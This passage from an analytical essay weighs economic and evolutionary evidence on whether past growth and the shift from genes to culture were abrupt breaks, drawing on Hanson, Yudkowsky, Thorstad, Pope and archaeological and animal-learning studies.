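| 1782–1913 | 2.04% | 34 years |

The Black Death, which came between the first two periods, cut output by 27%, so some of the growth after 1476 was recovery. But from the eve of the plague to 1781, before industry could have contributed much, output still doubled about every 230 years. That is four times as fast as Hanson's farming mode.

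The jump in growth at 1781 may partly reflect the use of straight trends, whose slope can only change abruptly. Crafts and Mills got a better fit by letting the last trend curve. In that version, growth rises from about 0.6% to roughly 1.4% at 1781, then climbs gradually to a peak of 2.27% in 1857 and declines until the series ends in 1913. So there is some evidence of an abrupt rise, followed by a gradual rise of about the same size.

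Growth in output per person changed at different dates. Output per person grew by 0.03% a year until 1663, by 0.84% until 1707, by 0.27% until 1822, and by 1.03% after that. Crafts and Mills chose these dates by eye, starting from a historical account of the period, so the exact years mean little. More importantly, growth per person began well before the Industrial Revolution and then slowed for a century.

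Bouscasse and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by another route. They wanted to measure productivity, or how much people could produce from given amounts of land, labour and equipment. In the simplest version of their model, the wage W depends on productivity A, the fixed amount of land Z and the number of workers L:

W = (1 − α) · A · (Z / L)^α.

When L rises, each worker has less land and the wage falls by an amount that depends on α. The Black Death makes it possible to estimate α, because it killed a large part of the workforce without directly changing anything else in the equation. Once α is known, any change in wages that isn't due to the number of workers must come from productivity.

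Between 1300 and 1450, repeated plagues halved the population and wages rose. The population then recovered and wages fell, until by 1630 both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300. Productivity had apparently barely grown in that time. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together, which required better methods. In the full model, Bouscasse and colleagues estimate productivity growth of zero before 1600, 2% a decade from 1600 to 1800, and 5% a decade from 1810 to 1860.

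The researchers estimated that the start of growth fell in the decades around 1600, using a model that could have placed it anywhere between 1550 and 1800, but they fixed the date of the 1810 change in advance. The size of that change depends on how they treat land. Steam engines burned coal, so energy no longer required fields and forests, and a growing population put less pressure on land. A model that ignores this produces a much larger jump in productivity in 1810.

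Estimates of English productivity still differ widely. The economic historian Gregory Clark's series shows productivity no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, while Bouscasse and colleagues estimate that it was 96% higher in 1850 than in 1500. Their estimate of zero growth before 1600 has a margin of error that includes the very slow growth Kremer's theory requires between 1200 and 1500, so the English data do not refute the theory.

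The British figures count more strongly against Hanson's version. The forecaster who based probabilities on Hanson's modes in 2022 had argued that world growth rose gradually only because countries industrialised at different dates. Christiano pointed out that growth rose gradually in Britain too. If industry were a new mode growing at 11% or 12% a year, the country where it began should have grown at close to that rate. British growth was little more than 2% a year at its nineteenth-century peak, and reached 3% only in the twentieth century. The forecaster conceded that the British figures favoured a smoother curve, though he still thought that something had changed between the early seventeenth century and the end of the Napoleonic Wars.

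Elsewhere in Europe, there were many periods of real growth in output per person before the nineteenth century, but later decline often cancelled the gains. Fouquet and Broadberry (2015) found this pattern in yearly data for six countries in *Seven Centuries of European Economic Growth and Decline*. Part of the change in the nineteenth century may have been that economies stopped losing what they had gained. A world series with one figure every few centuries would miss these rises and falls because it records only the net result.

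### What each reading must explain away

The evidence allows three readings of the growth record, and all three have trouble with some of it.

| Reading | What fits it | What it must explain away |
|---|---|---|
| Slow growth, then one rise | No clear acceleration before 1500; almost no productivity growth in England before 1600 | Signs of a separate jump at farming; English growth that began long before factories |
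| Several growth modes | Regional jumps when intensive farming began; faster growth than expected in the nineteenth century | A gradual rise in Britain, to far below the predicted rate |
| One accelerating curve | Faster growth in larger economies over the very long run; no single date for the change in England | Ancient data that can't show acceleration; growth since 1990 that is too slow |

Anyone who prefers one rise still has to accept that population grew before it, by about a hundredfold between 10,000 BC and 1500 on the usual estimates, though very slowly. It is harder to explain why energy, education, finance, government and research all changed within a few centuries. Christiano argued that a long list of causes makes a sudden change less likely, because independent causes would arrive at different times. Garfinkel answered that the causes were linked. He cited the economic historian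 Robert Allen, who argues that a boom in trade raised English wages, and that high wages and cheap coal made it worth inventing machines to save labour. Links of this kind could produce a fairly rapid change, but historians disagree about which ones mattered.

The theory of growth modes has no good explanation for the jumps between modes. Roodman noted that if we take a sum of exponentials literally, a tiny industrial economy already existed among the first hunters and took two million years to become noticeable. He knew of no simple equation in which the present state of an economy produces occasional jumps. If the sum is only a convenient description, as a defender could say, it gives no reason to expect another jump.

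The single curve has a theory behind it and is the only reading with no break. Christiano acknowledged that this reading would be seriously undermined if population had not grown before farming, because acceleration has to start from some growth. He thought early growth was slow but above zero. The data for that period are too poor to show whether he was right.

A slow start followed by one rise is the most modest hypothesis, and the English evidence supports it best, as long as the rise may take 250 years or more. Whether that is quick enough to count as a break depends on the unit of time. The period from 1600 to 1857, when British growth reached its nineteenth-century peak, is less than 3% of the time since farming began. But British output doubled nearly four times in that period, while world product doubled only seven or eight times in Hanson's whole farming era. Hanson measures eras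 in doublings when he estimates how long the industrial one will last, and by that measure industrialisation in Britain was too gradual to count as a break.

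## One break: a change in what does the designing

The blog reader who counted only one past singularity considered the process that produces new designs rather than the growth figures, but gave no argument for doing so. Yudkowsky supplied one that same month in *Optimization and the Singularity*, a reply to Hanson that he later republished as *Optimization and the Intelligence Explosion*. He treated the history of life as a history of improbably good designs and asked what had produced them. He thought that a machine that could redesign itself would break with everything since the first living thing, and that past growth could not show what would follow.

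In *Setting the Stage*, Hanson (2008) traced his disagreement with Yudkowsky to the concepts each used. Hanson used concepts that economists had long applied to innovation, while Yudkowsky had developed most of his own, and few other analysts had adopted them.

### Optimising power in bits

Yudkowsky used a car to illustrate the power of an optimisation process, which is its ability to find rare, good outcomes. If we put a car's parts together at random, the result would almost certainly not move. Engineers make a working car probable. Natural selection does the same for living things, where a better design is one that leaves more copies of itself.

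In a later post, *Optimization*, he proposed a way to measure this power. Rank all possible outcomes by the preferences of the process, and let p be the share of them that are at least as good as the one it achieved. Its power in bits is then

−log₂ p,

which is the number of times we would have to halve the full set of possibilities to get down to that share.

Suppose a van must leave a depot, visit ten shops and return by the shortest route. The shops can be visited in 3,628,800 different orders. If a driver picks an order at random, typically half of all orders will be at least as short, which counts as one bit. If only 3,544 orders are at least as short as the driver's, or about 1 in 1,024, the driver has achieved 10 bits. The shortest route and its reverse have the same length, so the maximum is −log₂(2/3,628,800), or about 20.8 bits.

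Bits measure how rare an outcome is, not how much better it is, so the 20.8-bit route might be only a few minutes quicker than the 10-bit one. The number of bits also depends on which outcomes we count as possible and on knowing what the process prefers. Hanson commented that, without some limit on the preferences we consider, any behaviour might count as optimising something. Yudkowsky answered that describing a process as optimising is worthwhile only when its supposed preferences help to predict what happens next.

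A computer that checked every order would score the full 20.8 bits without any cleverness. For this reason Yudkowsky defined intelligence as efficient optimisation, or power divided by the resources used. By that standard natural selection is powerful but unintelligent. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky 2013) gives the example of a mutation with a 3% advantage, which would need 768 generations to spread through a sexually reproducing population of 100,000. In humans that is about 19,000 years. A programmer can design a mechanism with hundreds of interacting parts in a day.

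### Designs and the process that makes them

Yudkowsky's account of history separates the object level, the things a process designs, from the meta level, the process itself. Before humans existed, cats and butterflies were at the object level, and natural selection was at the meta level. A cat is far more complicated than natural selection's cycle of mutation, recombination and reproduction, but a better cat does not improve that cycle.

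Natural selection did nearly all the designing until human brains gained both range and the ability to accumulate knowledge, because other animals' brains lack both. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a beaver can't work out how to build a hive. Cats learn, but what a cat has learned disappears when it dies. People could design an enormous variety of things, too quickly for natural selection to have played much part, and language and later writing let each generation start from what the last one knew.

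This second process has also barely changed its own machinery. People today have the same parts of the brain as the first farmers. Writing and science change how people think, but only shallowly. Working out Bayes's theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, did not make its discoverer always reason by it. Yudkowsky calls a designing level like this protected, meaning that its designs do not alter it.

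He allowed for a few exceptions, such as sex, which changed natural selection itself by combining genes from two parents, and science, which changed how people search for ideas. These changes were far less complex than a cat or a brain, but in his account each began a new epoch in which everything went faster. During the rest of history, better designs were always close to good ones, but the way of searching for them didn't improve, like someone jumping between nearby islands without their legs getting stronger.

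A machine that could rewrite its own design could improve every part of itself that does the designing, and each improvement could help it find the next. Its first hardware and the laws of physics would stay fixed, but they would not do the designing. Yudkowsky did not think this access would be enough by itself. He thought a weak machine would achieve nothing with it, just as a chimpanzee would achieve nothing if it could edit its own brain.

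### The wrong graph

Hanson plotted product against time. Yudkowsky told him "you are drawing the wrong graph" and asked for product against optimising power, the amount of search that went into producing it. While the designer stays the same, the two graphs have much the same shape, because every year adds about the same amount of search. If the designer gets faster, each year contains more search, and a curve drawn against years no longer reliably predicts later growth.

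*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Suppose engineers have been doubling the speed of computer chips every two years, and researchers who run on the chips take over the work. Once the chips are twice as fast, so are the researchers, who finish the next doubling in one year, the one after in six months, and so on. All the doublings together take four years. Each doubling still takes two years of the researchers' own working time, but in calendar time chip speed has a finite-time blow-up.

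The algebra is short. Let v be the speed of the chips and s the working time the researchers have experienced, with v = e^(cs). While people do the research, s is the same as calendar time t, and growth is exponential. When the researchers run on the chips, s advances at the rate v, so

dv/dt = cv · ds/dt = cv².

This is the hyperbolic equation with k = 1. (Here the researchers speed up continuously instead of at each doubling, which brings the blow-up forward to 2.9 years.)

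In the discussion of another post, *Sustained Strong Recursion*, Yudkowsky described recursion more generally as rewriting y = F(t) as dy/dt = F(y). If F is flat or bounded, very little happens. He used this to explain why compilers, which translate programs into machine code, do not take off when they work on themselves. A compiler can make itself faster, but the faster version finds no further improvements. Hanson replied that which AIs would behave differently was an open question. According to a summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement*, Yudkowsky expected a process turned on itself to either stall or explode, and thought it extremely unlikely to settle at anything like a human pace.

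Improvement can also continue without stalling or blowing up. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that a blow-up requires the time for each round of improvement to shrink towards zero quickly enough. How much each round achieves matters far less. If doubling chip speed always took at least a month, the first five doublings would take just under four years, and speed would then double every month. It would grow 4,096-fold a year but remain finite at every date.

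The first nuclear reactor, in 1942, illustrates why the length of a round matters. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes because some neutrons appeared only after a delay. Yudkowsky notes that with the same factor and no delay, it would have doubled every tenth of a second.

If each round takes some minimum time, the curve starts as a slow exponential, accelerates, becomes a much faster exponential and then levels off. Apart from the leveling off, this looks like one of Hanson's growth-mode switches. The recursion argument is therefore compatible with the shape of his curve, but it gives a reason to doubt that past switches can be used to predict how fast the next mode will be.

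Yudkowsky illustrated this complaint with two possible inventions. He could believe that drugs that each raised IQ by five points would cut the economy's doubling time to about seven years, but not that a self-improving superintelligence with molecular factories would be limited to a doubling time of a month. Forecasting one month for both seemed absurd to him. Hanson answered that his estimate covered whichever innovation came next, and that he had never said all innovations would have the same effect. Neither man had claimed that a fully general AI would be the next big innovation, so their forecasts did not necessarily conflict.

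### Counting by depth

How many breaks this scheme yields depends on how deep a change has to go.

| What counts as a break | Past cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| The whole designing process becomes open to redesign | None | 0 |
| A new designer takes over from an older one | Genes to human thought | 1 |
| A new kind of optimisation process begins | Natural selection, human thought | 2 |
| An existing process changes how it searches | Cells, DNA, sex, writing, science | About 5 |
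| An invention opens the way to many others | Many-celled bodies, neurons, farming and others | No fixed number |

The second row gives the blog reader's answer. The third gives Yudkowsky's, from 2013, when he wrote that a graph of the order created per unit of time would have two discontinuities. The answers differ only over whether the origin of life counts as a change of designer, given that nothing was designing before it. As Yudkowsky explains in *The First World Takeover*, a star that burned longer did not make the next star any better. Without a search that builds on its successes, something with 40 bits of optimisation turns up about once in a trillion tries.

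The top row matters most to Yudkowsky's forecast because it contains no past cases. When Hanson put humans, farming and industry in one class, Yudkowsky replied that he would compare the start of full recursion only with the dawn of life, and only in size.

The fourth row is the least certain. In *Life's Story Continues*, Yudkowsky called it "a matter of taste" whether cells belong there. Cells don't change the cycle of mutation, reproduction and selection, but they make a group of genes succeed or fail together. DNA drastically changed which designs were reachable and also stored information more accurately, and Yudkowsky joked that his abstractions were already breaking down by that point. We can reasonably choose the second row, which is about whether a new designer took over, but other choices are also consistent with the history.

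### Has the designer ever stayed the same?

Brains rewire themselves. Blind people can learn to find their way by echoes, reading braille recruits the visual cortex, and a part of the brain involved in navigation grows in taxi drivers. A defender of the scheme can answer that these changes follow learning rules set by genes, that nobody chooses them in detail, and that they disappear when the person dies. Nobody has yet used what they learned to give themselves a brain that learns much better.

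This answer is less convincing if the designer is society rather than a single brain. Yudkowsky himself said that building a nuclear power station takes an economy and a history of science as well as several crews of people, which was one reason he spoke of optimisation processes instead of optimisers. Schools, laboratories, firms and computers are part of that process, and people constantly redesign them.

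The amount of search per year has not been constant either, although Yudkowsky's essay treats it as roughly so. World population has grown about 2,000-fold since 10,000 BC. Yudkowsky conceded part of this when Hanson raised farming, which had not occurred to him as a major innovation. Farming supported about a hundred times as many people on the same land, so many more minds were at work, even if poor food made them think slightly worse. Its surpluses also fed specialists, and people in cities then invented writing. Farming, an object-level invention, had therefore strengthened the process that designs things.

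The individual brain is still the main component of society that people have not been able to redesign, so the case for a future break depends on how much the brain has limited the other components.

Natural selection has improved itself too. DNA, chromosomes and sex all affect how well a population can evolve, and people who write programs that imitate evolution find that selection achieves little until they have designed a suitable structure for it to work on. Yudkowsky replies that a feature spreads only if it benefits its carriers within a generation or two, even if it would speed up evolution a thousand generations later. Improvements to evolution were therefore rare and accidental, and he thought a creative biologist could come up with five more in five minutes. Engineers, or a machine, could choose a change for its later effects. This seems right, so evolution's self-improvement matters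 more for counting past breaks than for the argument about a future one.

### If improvements get harder to find

Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues that self-improvement would slow down long before it produced an explosion, because good ideas become harder to find. A billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but fewer than one in the 2000s. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept up Moore's law, the doubling of chip capacity every two years, only by increasing their research effort eighteen-fold. Thorstad adds that artificial researchers would face the same difficulty, because it comes from the problem itself rather than from who is working on it.

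These figures are close to the graph Yudkowsky asked for, since they compare research effort with the improvement it produced. The chip figures weaken the argument less than they seem to. A doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 makes about 21 doublings, while research effort rose eighteen-fold, or just over four doublings. Each chip doubling therefore took about 14% more effort than the one before. If the researchers ran on the chips, each chip doubling would also double the effort available. In Solomonoff's example, every doubling would then take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, and the blow-up would come after 4.7 years instead of 4.

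The same arithmetic bears on Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom, who wrote that intelligence grows at a rate equal to

optimisation power / recalcitrance.

Optimisation power here means design effort weighted by quality, not a number of bits. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Bostrom cited Moore's law as a case where roughly constant effort had produced exponential growth, so that recalcitrance fell as the system improved. Thorstad is right that the effort was far from constant, since it rose eighteen-fold. But the chips improved roughly three-million-fold, so the effort per unit of chip capacity still fell enormously.

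Two of Thorstad's other objections are stronger, and one concerns bottlenecks. If nine-tenths of a job can go arbitrarily fast and the last tenth can't speed up, the whole job becomes at most ten times faster. A two-year chip doubling would then never take less than 2.4 months, which limits growth to 32-fold a year and rules out a blow-up. Mining materials, building factories and supplying energy could each plausibly be the slow tenth.

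The other concerns what the loop increases, since faster chips are not the same as more intelligence. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say computers became 33 million times as intelligent. Thorstad cites research in which exponentially more computing power brought only linear gains in chess and Go ratings, protein folding and weather prediction.

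However, whether a gain is linear depends on the scale. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that chess ratings are logarithmic, so steady progress in rating points is exponential progress in the odds of winning. Yudkowsky compares Deep Blue, rated about 2,700, with a later program that reached about 3,200 with a fifth of the computing power. That 500-point gap gives the later program odds of roughly 18 to 1. Bits are logarithmic too, and each extra bit doubles the number of tries a blind search needs. Linear gains on such scales do not show that self-improvement must fizzle out, but nobody can show that it won't until people reach some agreement on which scale matters for designing the next machine.

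Yudkowsky's main evidence that improvements need not get much harder comes from human ancestry. Natural selection exerted roughly constant pressure on our ancestors, and it did not take ten times as long to get from Homo erectus to Homo sapiens as from Australopithecus to Homo erectus. This evidence is weak because it comes from a single lineage, and if improvements had become too hard in that lineage, nobody would be here to study it. It also covers only the range from ape to human, while the forecast is about intelligence above the human level.

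The objections make a true blow-up unlikely and leave the speed and extent of self-improvement very uncertain, but they do not show that self-improvement would stay at a human pace. AI has also started to take part in its own improvement. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes, it already helps write the code for new AI systems and runs experiments to improve them, though people are still involved in each round.

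### Testing the scheme against history

In a reply titled *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, Hanson tried to derive testable predictions from the scheme. If the depth of a change determines its effect, natural selection and human culture should have brought the largest jumps in growth. Cells, sex, writing and science should have brought smaller ones, and other inventions the smallest. He found little support for this ranking in the fossil record, and thought the economic record clearly contradicted it. In his data, the transitions to humans, farming and industry were of similar size. Writing appeared at roughly the same time as farming, but few people could write, and what they wrote did little for farmers. Scientific thinking had appeared in many times and places without starting an industrial revolution.

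Yudkowsky said it had not occurred to him to derive such predictions. He was interested in how fast useful information accumulates, and output can be a poor guide to that. If a new kind of wolf uses 10% more energy and hunts 20% better, it may replace the old kind. But if prey is limited, there will be fewer wolves than before, despite the better design. When the blog Less Wrong reran *Eliezer's Meta-Level Determinism*, a reader added that deeper changes should take longer to affect output. A new tool raises output at once, but a better way of inventing tools raises it only after the tools have been invented, so writing need not have caused a sudden rise in growth.

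These replies are reasonable, but each removes a way to prove the scheme wrong. Hanson asked why anyone should expect a future change at the meta level to speed up growth if past ones had no clear connection with faster growth. Yudkowsky answered that he tried to use his theory only for easy questions, such as whether self-improvement would fall within the narrow range that allows a smooth transition. The chip calculations suggest that even this question is not easy, because the answer depends on the minimum length of a round.

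The two men were closer on history than this exchange suggests. Yudkowsky denied that only deep changes have large effects. He said that evolution itself hardly changed between the first sexually reproducing animals and humans, yet brains became far more sophisticated. Hanson accepted that deeper innovations may well have larger effects on average, but he also wanted to consider other factors, such as how many new designs an innovation makes possible.

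The measurement problem remained in 2013, when Yudkowsky conceded that the rarity of the designs a process finds "does not correspond very directly to most historical observables". Output is easier to estimate, at least for recent centuries, so Hanson's model can be tested, and its preferred version failed on growth since 2000. Nobody has a comparable series measuring rarity in bits for the history of life or technology. The claim of two discontinuities can still be checked more roughly, because a slow handover from genes to culture would leave only one.

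## How sudden the change from genes to culture was

Hanson, Yudkowsky and the blog reader all include the change from genes to shared human thought in their accounts. It counts as a discrete break only if it was a change of kind and finished quickly compared with the era before it. To test this, we can ask whether it brought a new way of passing on information, made improvement much faster, and took a short time.

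### Language among the major transitions

Biologists have a list of changes in how living things store and pass on information. In *The major evolutionary transitions*, Szathmáry and Maynard Smith (1995) saw no theoretical reason for living things to become more complex over time, but suggested that some had done so through a series of such changes. Their book of the same year, *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, starts with the origin of life and ends with human language.

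A second feature of many of these transitions is that things that could once reproduce by themselves can afterwards do so only as parts of something larger. The complex cells of animals and plants, for example, probably began as a union of two simpler microbes. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* repeats the common criticism that language, eighth on the original list, lacks this feature. People who share a language have not merged into a higher-level individual, and they still have children of their own.

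Szathmáry (2015), in *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0*, shortened the list of major transitions to seven, partly by treating sex as a step towards complex cells, but kept language as the last one. He admitted that human groups change their membership too often to resemble a body or a beehive. But they have other features of a transition, such as cooperation between unrelated people, a negotiable division of labour, and a powerful new system of inheritance.

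Szathmáry calls an inheritance system unlimited if the number of possible messages vastly exceeds the number of individuals. A species with 30 calls, each used alone, can pass on only 30 messages. A language with a thousand words has 10³⁰ possible strings of ten words. Even if only one string in a trillion makes sense, 10¹⁸ messages remain, far more than the number of people who have ever lived.

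Language therefore easily qualifies as a new way of passing on information, but so do other entries on the list, including the genetic code. The theory supports the blog reader's view that language was a break, but not the claim that it was the only one. A better reason to single out language is that natural selection still produced the new designs after the earlier transitions, whereas Szathmáry thinks most human change is now cultural. He also thinks medicine, social care and farming have gradually weakened natural selection on people.

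The theory may also apply to the future. According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg have asked whether humans and AI might become so interdependent that natural selection acts on them as a unit.

Szathmáry describes the human transition as a series of steps. It began when Homo erectus, an early human species, drove predators away from carcasses and needed a few words to organise this. Simple language and help from grandmothers came next, followed by grammar and competition between groups with different cultures. He also notes that nobody can yet measure whether a lineage is 20% or 90% of the way through a transition.

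### Brains, tools and lessons

Brain size is the easiest part of the change to measure. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* reports that the brains of our lineage grew from about 350 millilitres to an average of 1,499 over some seven million years. They therefore doubled every 3.3 million years, which is about ten times as fast as in Hanson's era of growing animal brains but still extremely slow.

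The same article argues that brain size often stayed the same for long periods rather than growing smoothly. In *Hominin brain size increase has emerged from within-species encephalization*, Püschel, Nicholson and colleagues (2024) analysed 285 skulls and reached a different conclusion. They separated changes within each species from differences between species, allowed for body size, and repeated the analysis on a thousand possible family trees. They found that brains grew gradually within species, and faster in the more recent ones. The researchers still disagree about the pauses, but neither analysis suggests a single jump that could have created a new kind of learner.

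Brain size is also a poor measure of culture. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* describes Homo floresiensis, a small human species that lived in Indonesia until about 50,000 years ago. The species had a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres, roughly the size of a great ape's, but made sophisticated tools.

Tools are more direct evidence of what people passed on. Cumulative culture is the build-up of improvements over generations, until people can do things that none of them could have invented alone. To find out when it began, Paige and Perreault (2024), in *3.3 million years of stone tool complexity*, counted the steps needed to make stone tools of different ages. They compared these counts with an estimate of what is possible without cumulative culture, based on tools made by other primates, by inexperienced people and by striking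 stones at random. Arizona State University's *ASU study points to origin of cumulative culture in human evolution* (2024) reports the results.

| Period | Steps needed to make a tool | Compared with tools made without cumulative culture |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 to 1.8 million years ago | 1–6 | Within the same range |
| 1.8 million to 600,000 years ago | 4–7 | Overlapping, and slightly above |
| After 600,000 years ago | 5–18 | Mostly well above |

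Paige and Perreault concluded that people came to rely on cumulative culture around 600,000 years ago. The longest sequence had grown by only one step in the previous 1.2 million years, then grew by eleven steps in at most 600,000 years, which is at least twenty times as fast. This figure is rough because it depends on the most complicated tool in each period, and archaeologists are more likely to find an unusual tool in a period with more sites. Simple tools also remained in use, as the low end of the last range shows.

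Stone tools might also give too late a date, since people could have built up knowledge about plants, hunting or wood long before they made tools that took 18 steps. Henrich argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* that genes and culture have shaped each other for over a million years. *Human socio-cultural evolution in light of evolutionary transitions* describes a model in which the human transition happened before 500,000 years ago, and possibly as early as two million years ago.

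In *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, Colagè and d'Errico (2025) looked at a much wider range of evidence. They scored 103 practices, from simple stone tools to beads, burials and sea crossings, on how much they would have depended on each of 19 ways of learning, such as watching from a distance, watching a deliberate demonstration, and listening to an explanation.

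Deliberate demonstration was the main method from about two million to 400,000 years ago. Effective explanation, perhaps with gestures as well as words, existed by 600,000 years ago and became the main method by around 300,000 years ago. Lessons organised into separate parts became more important later. Colagè and d'Errico think modern language emerged between 200,000 and 100,000 years ago. They found periods of faster change, but no abrupt change in 3.3 million years.

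Nobody can observe prehistoric teaching, so the scores are judgements about what someone would need to learn each skill. Colagè and d'Errico revised some of them after talking to specialists, but if experts tend to assume that harder skills need more explanation, teaching will seem to improve gradually as skills get harder. Their results are therefore only moderate evidence against a sudden change in teaching. However, the evidence from tools and brains, which doesn't depend on these scores, also points to a gradual change.

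### What chimpanzees and bumblebees can learn

Learning from others is much older than humans, but some researchers have argued that apes copy only what each of them could have worked out alone. Van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) tested this at a sanctuary in Zambia in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*. They gave two groups, totalling 66 chimpanzees, a box that released food if an animal fetched a wooden ball, pulled out a drawer, held it open, put the ball in and pushed the drawer shut. No chimpanzee managed this in three months, though about 75 balls lay nearby.

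The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her over 39 two-hour sessions. Fourteen more chimpanzees learned the skill, all after seeing at least nine successful attempts. Three months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life, so one might eventually have solved the box alone. Most of the recordings from the first stage were also lost in a theft, though the researchers had seen many of the failed attempts.

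*Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone* (Bridges, Royka and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result with a smaller box. A bee had to push a blue tab, for no reward, before it could push a red one and reach sugar water. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 days and a third for 24, and no bee opened one. Bees that could watch a trained demonstrator had at most 13 hours with the boxes, and 5 of 15 learned to open them. The researchers could train the demonstrators only by adding a temporary reward for the first step.

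These experiments make it hard to argue that humans were the first animals to learn from others what they had failed to discover alone. But in both, people invented the skill and taught it to the first animal, and neither tested whether the learners would improve it. And in *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees*, four chimpanzees failed to learn to make and use sharp stone flakes even after demonstrations. Humans were probably the first to repeatedly improve what they learned, helped by much better teaching and eventually by language. All three could have developed gradually.

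### Pope's argument

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, explains how the change from genes to culture could have been so large without a sudden improvement in the brain. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly grow much faster than its training alone could improve them. People who expect it often point to human history, in which natural selection slowly built human brains and people's abilities then grew far faster than natural selection could have improved them.

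Pope starts from the fact that animals learn throughout their lives but lose nearly everything they have learned when they die. If a brain makes two small adjustments a second and a generation lasts 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in the time natural selection takes to make one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn reached the next generation and stayed in the culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

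The calculation assumes that one adjustment in a brain is worth at least as much as one generation of natural selection, which nobody can check. The share of learning that people pass on, one part in 10,000, is also an assumption. If it were one part in 1.2 billion, culture would be no faster than genes. The gain in speed depends on this share, so it would have come gradually if the share rose gradually. The twentyfold speed-up in stone tools is much smaller than Pope's figure, but steps in toolmaking do not measure everything people learned.

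On this account, the brain had long been a fast learner, and the large gain came when people began to keep what it learned. Pope argues that no comparable gain is available to AI, because developers don't devote billions of times more computing power to learners that they then delete. He still thinks AI progress could become very fast if AI systems do AI research or look for their own training data. But the causes would differ, so he sees no point in using human evolution to predict it.

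One critic replied that we don't understand the human case well enough to rule it out as a guide. Many animals already pass on information through imitation, teaching and changes to their surroundings, so it is odd to suppose that natural selection had not already produced such an obvious improvement. The later experiments with chimpanzees and bumblebees support this objection. The critic suggested that culture might have been what was new. Ideas spread from brain to brain and outlive the people who hold them, so a second kind of evolution could begin once ideas could sustain themselves.

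A process like this can have a threshold even if the learners improve smoothly. Suppose 100 people know a skill, and each teaches it to an average of 0.9 people in the next generation. After 20 generations, only about 12 people still know it. If each teaches an average of 1.1 people instead, about 670 know it. A small improvement in teaching can therefore determine whether a skill disappears or spreads, and only a skill that lasts can become the basis for another.

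This is the best reply to Pope, because it explains how a small change in the learner could have sudden effects. But each skill has its own threshold, and easy skills would have passed theirs first. In *A continuous record of early human stone tool production*, Key, Williams and colleagues (2025) found no gap in Africa's oldest toolmaking tradition long enough to suggest that people had forgotten how to make stone tools. Simple flaking had probably become self-sustaining long before 18-step tools appeared. Crossing many small thresholds at different times would look gradual in the archaeological record.

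The critic also found a possible parallel in AI. In 2023, a new idea explained to the language model GPT-4 was gone by the next conversation, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. If the parallel holds, Pope may have been too quick to say that no such reserve exists. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* adds that a case we understand can still be evidence about others, since otherwise almost every historical comparison would be excluded. But Pope is right that anyone making the comparison needs to show that the same cause is at work.

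### How long is quick?

The change from genes to culture was quick compared with the time natural selection had already been at work. If we count from the first complex tools, about 600,000 years ago, to the latest date for modern language, about 100,000 years ago, the change took about 500,000 years. Natural selection had been at work for about 3.5 billion years, 7,000 times as long. Even if we start with the oldest stone tools, 3.3 million years ago, the change took less than a tenth of one per cent of the time before it.

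The change from genes to culture was slow compared with the pace at which natural selection can change a species. Half a million years is about 20,000 human generations, which is long enough for 26 mutations like the one in Yudkowsky's example to spread one after another, and for many more to spread at the same time. Genes had plenty of time to adapt to culture while it was taking over, and culture was partly a product of genes throughout.

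The change therefore counts as a discrete break in the history of life, but not in the history of humans. It would look like a vertical line on a graph covering 3.5 billion years, which fits Yudkowsky's claim of a discontinuity, but like a long slope on a graph of the last three million years. Anyone alive at the time would have had no reason to think anything unusual was happening.

### A long wait for faster growth

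Growth did not speed up noticeably when culture began to accumulate. In Hanson's model, the forager population doubled only about once every 250,000 years. The table shows how many times it would have doubled between each proposed date for the change and the start of farming, about 12,000 years ago.

| Proposed date | Years ago | Doublings before farming |
|---|---|---|
| Earliest date in the model of a human transition | 2 million | 8.9 |
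| Genes and culture shaping each other (Henrich) | Over 1 million | More than 4.4 |
| Complex stone tools (Paige and Perreault) | 600,000 | 2.6 |
| Modern language (Colagè and d’Errico) | 200,000–100,000 | 0.8–0.4 |

Even the latest of these dates is almost 90,000 years before farming began, a gap more than seven times as long as farming has existed. With Paige and Perreault's date, the gap is nearly 590,000 years, and the population grew only about sixfold in that time.

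Hanson's population figures show no acceleration around 600,000 years ago. In his figures, the population doubled about every 220,000 years from two million years ago to 750,000 BC. If we take the usual estimate of four million people in 10,000 BC, it doubled about every 247,000 years between 750,000 BC and 10,000 BC. These three population estimates are very rough and would miss a brief burst of growth between them, but they make it unlikely that cumulative culture immediately produced a growth mode a hundred times faster than the last.

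The optimisation process can therefore change without a visible jump in growth. Growth can also rise when no new process has just appeared, as it did after farming began. The first farmers had already inherited language and cumulative culture from a very long line of foragers. This supports the blog reader's view that human growth figures are a poor guide to changes in the optimisation process.

Cumulative culture may still have been necessary for faster growth without being enough to start it, since farming needed knowledge that took many generations to build up. Kremer's theory also gives a reason for the delay, since a small population has few inventors. If growth depended on population as it does in his data, the half a million people alive in 750,000 BC would have needed about 280,000 years to double, which is close to the estimated pace. But the ten thousand alive two million years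 ago would have needed about 14 million years, far longer than the early population seems to have taken. The theory therefore explains the slow growth after 750,000 BC better than the growth before it.

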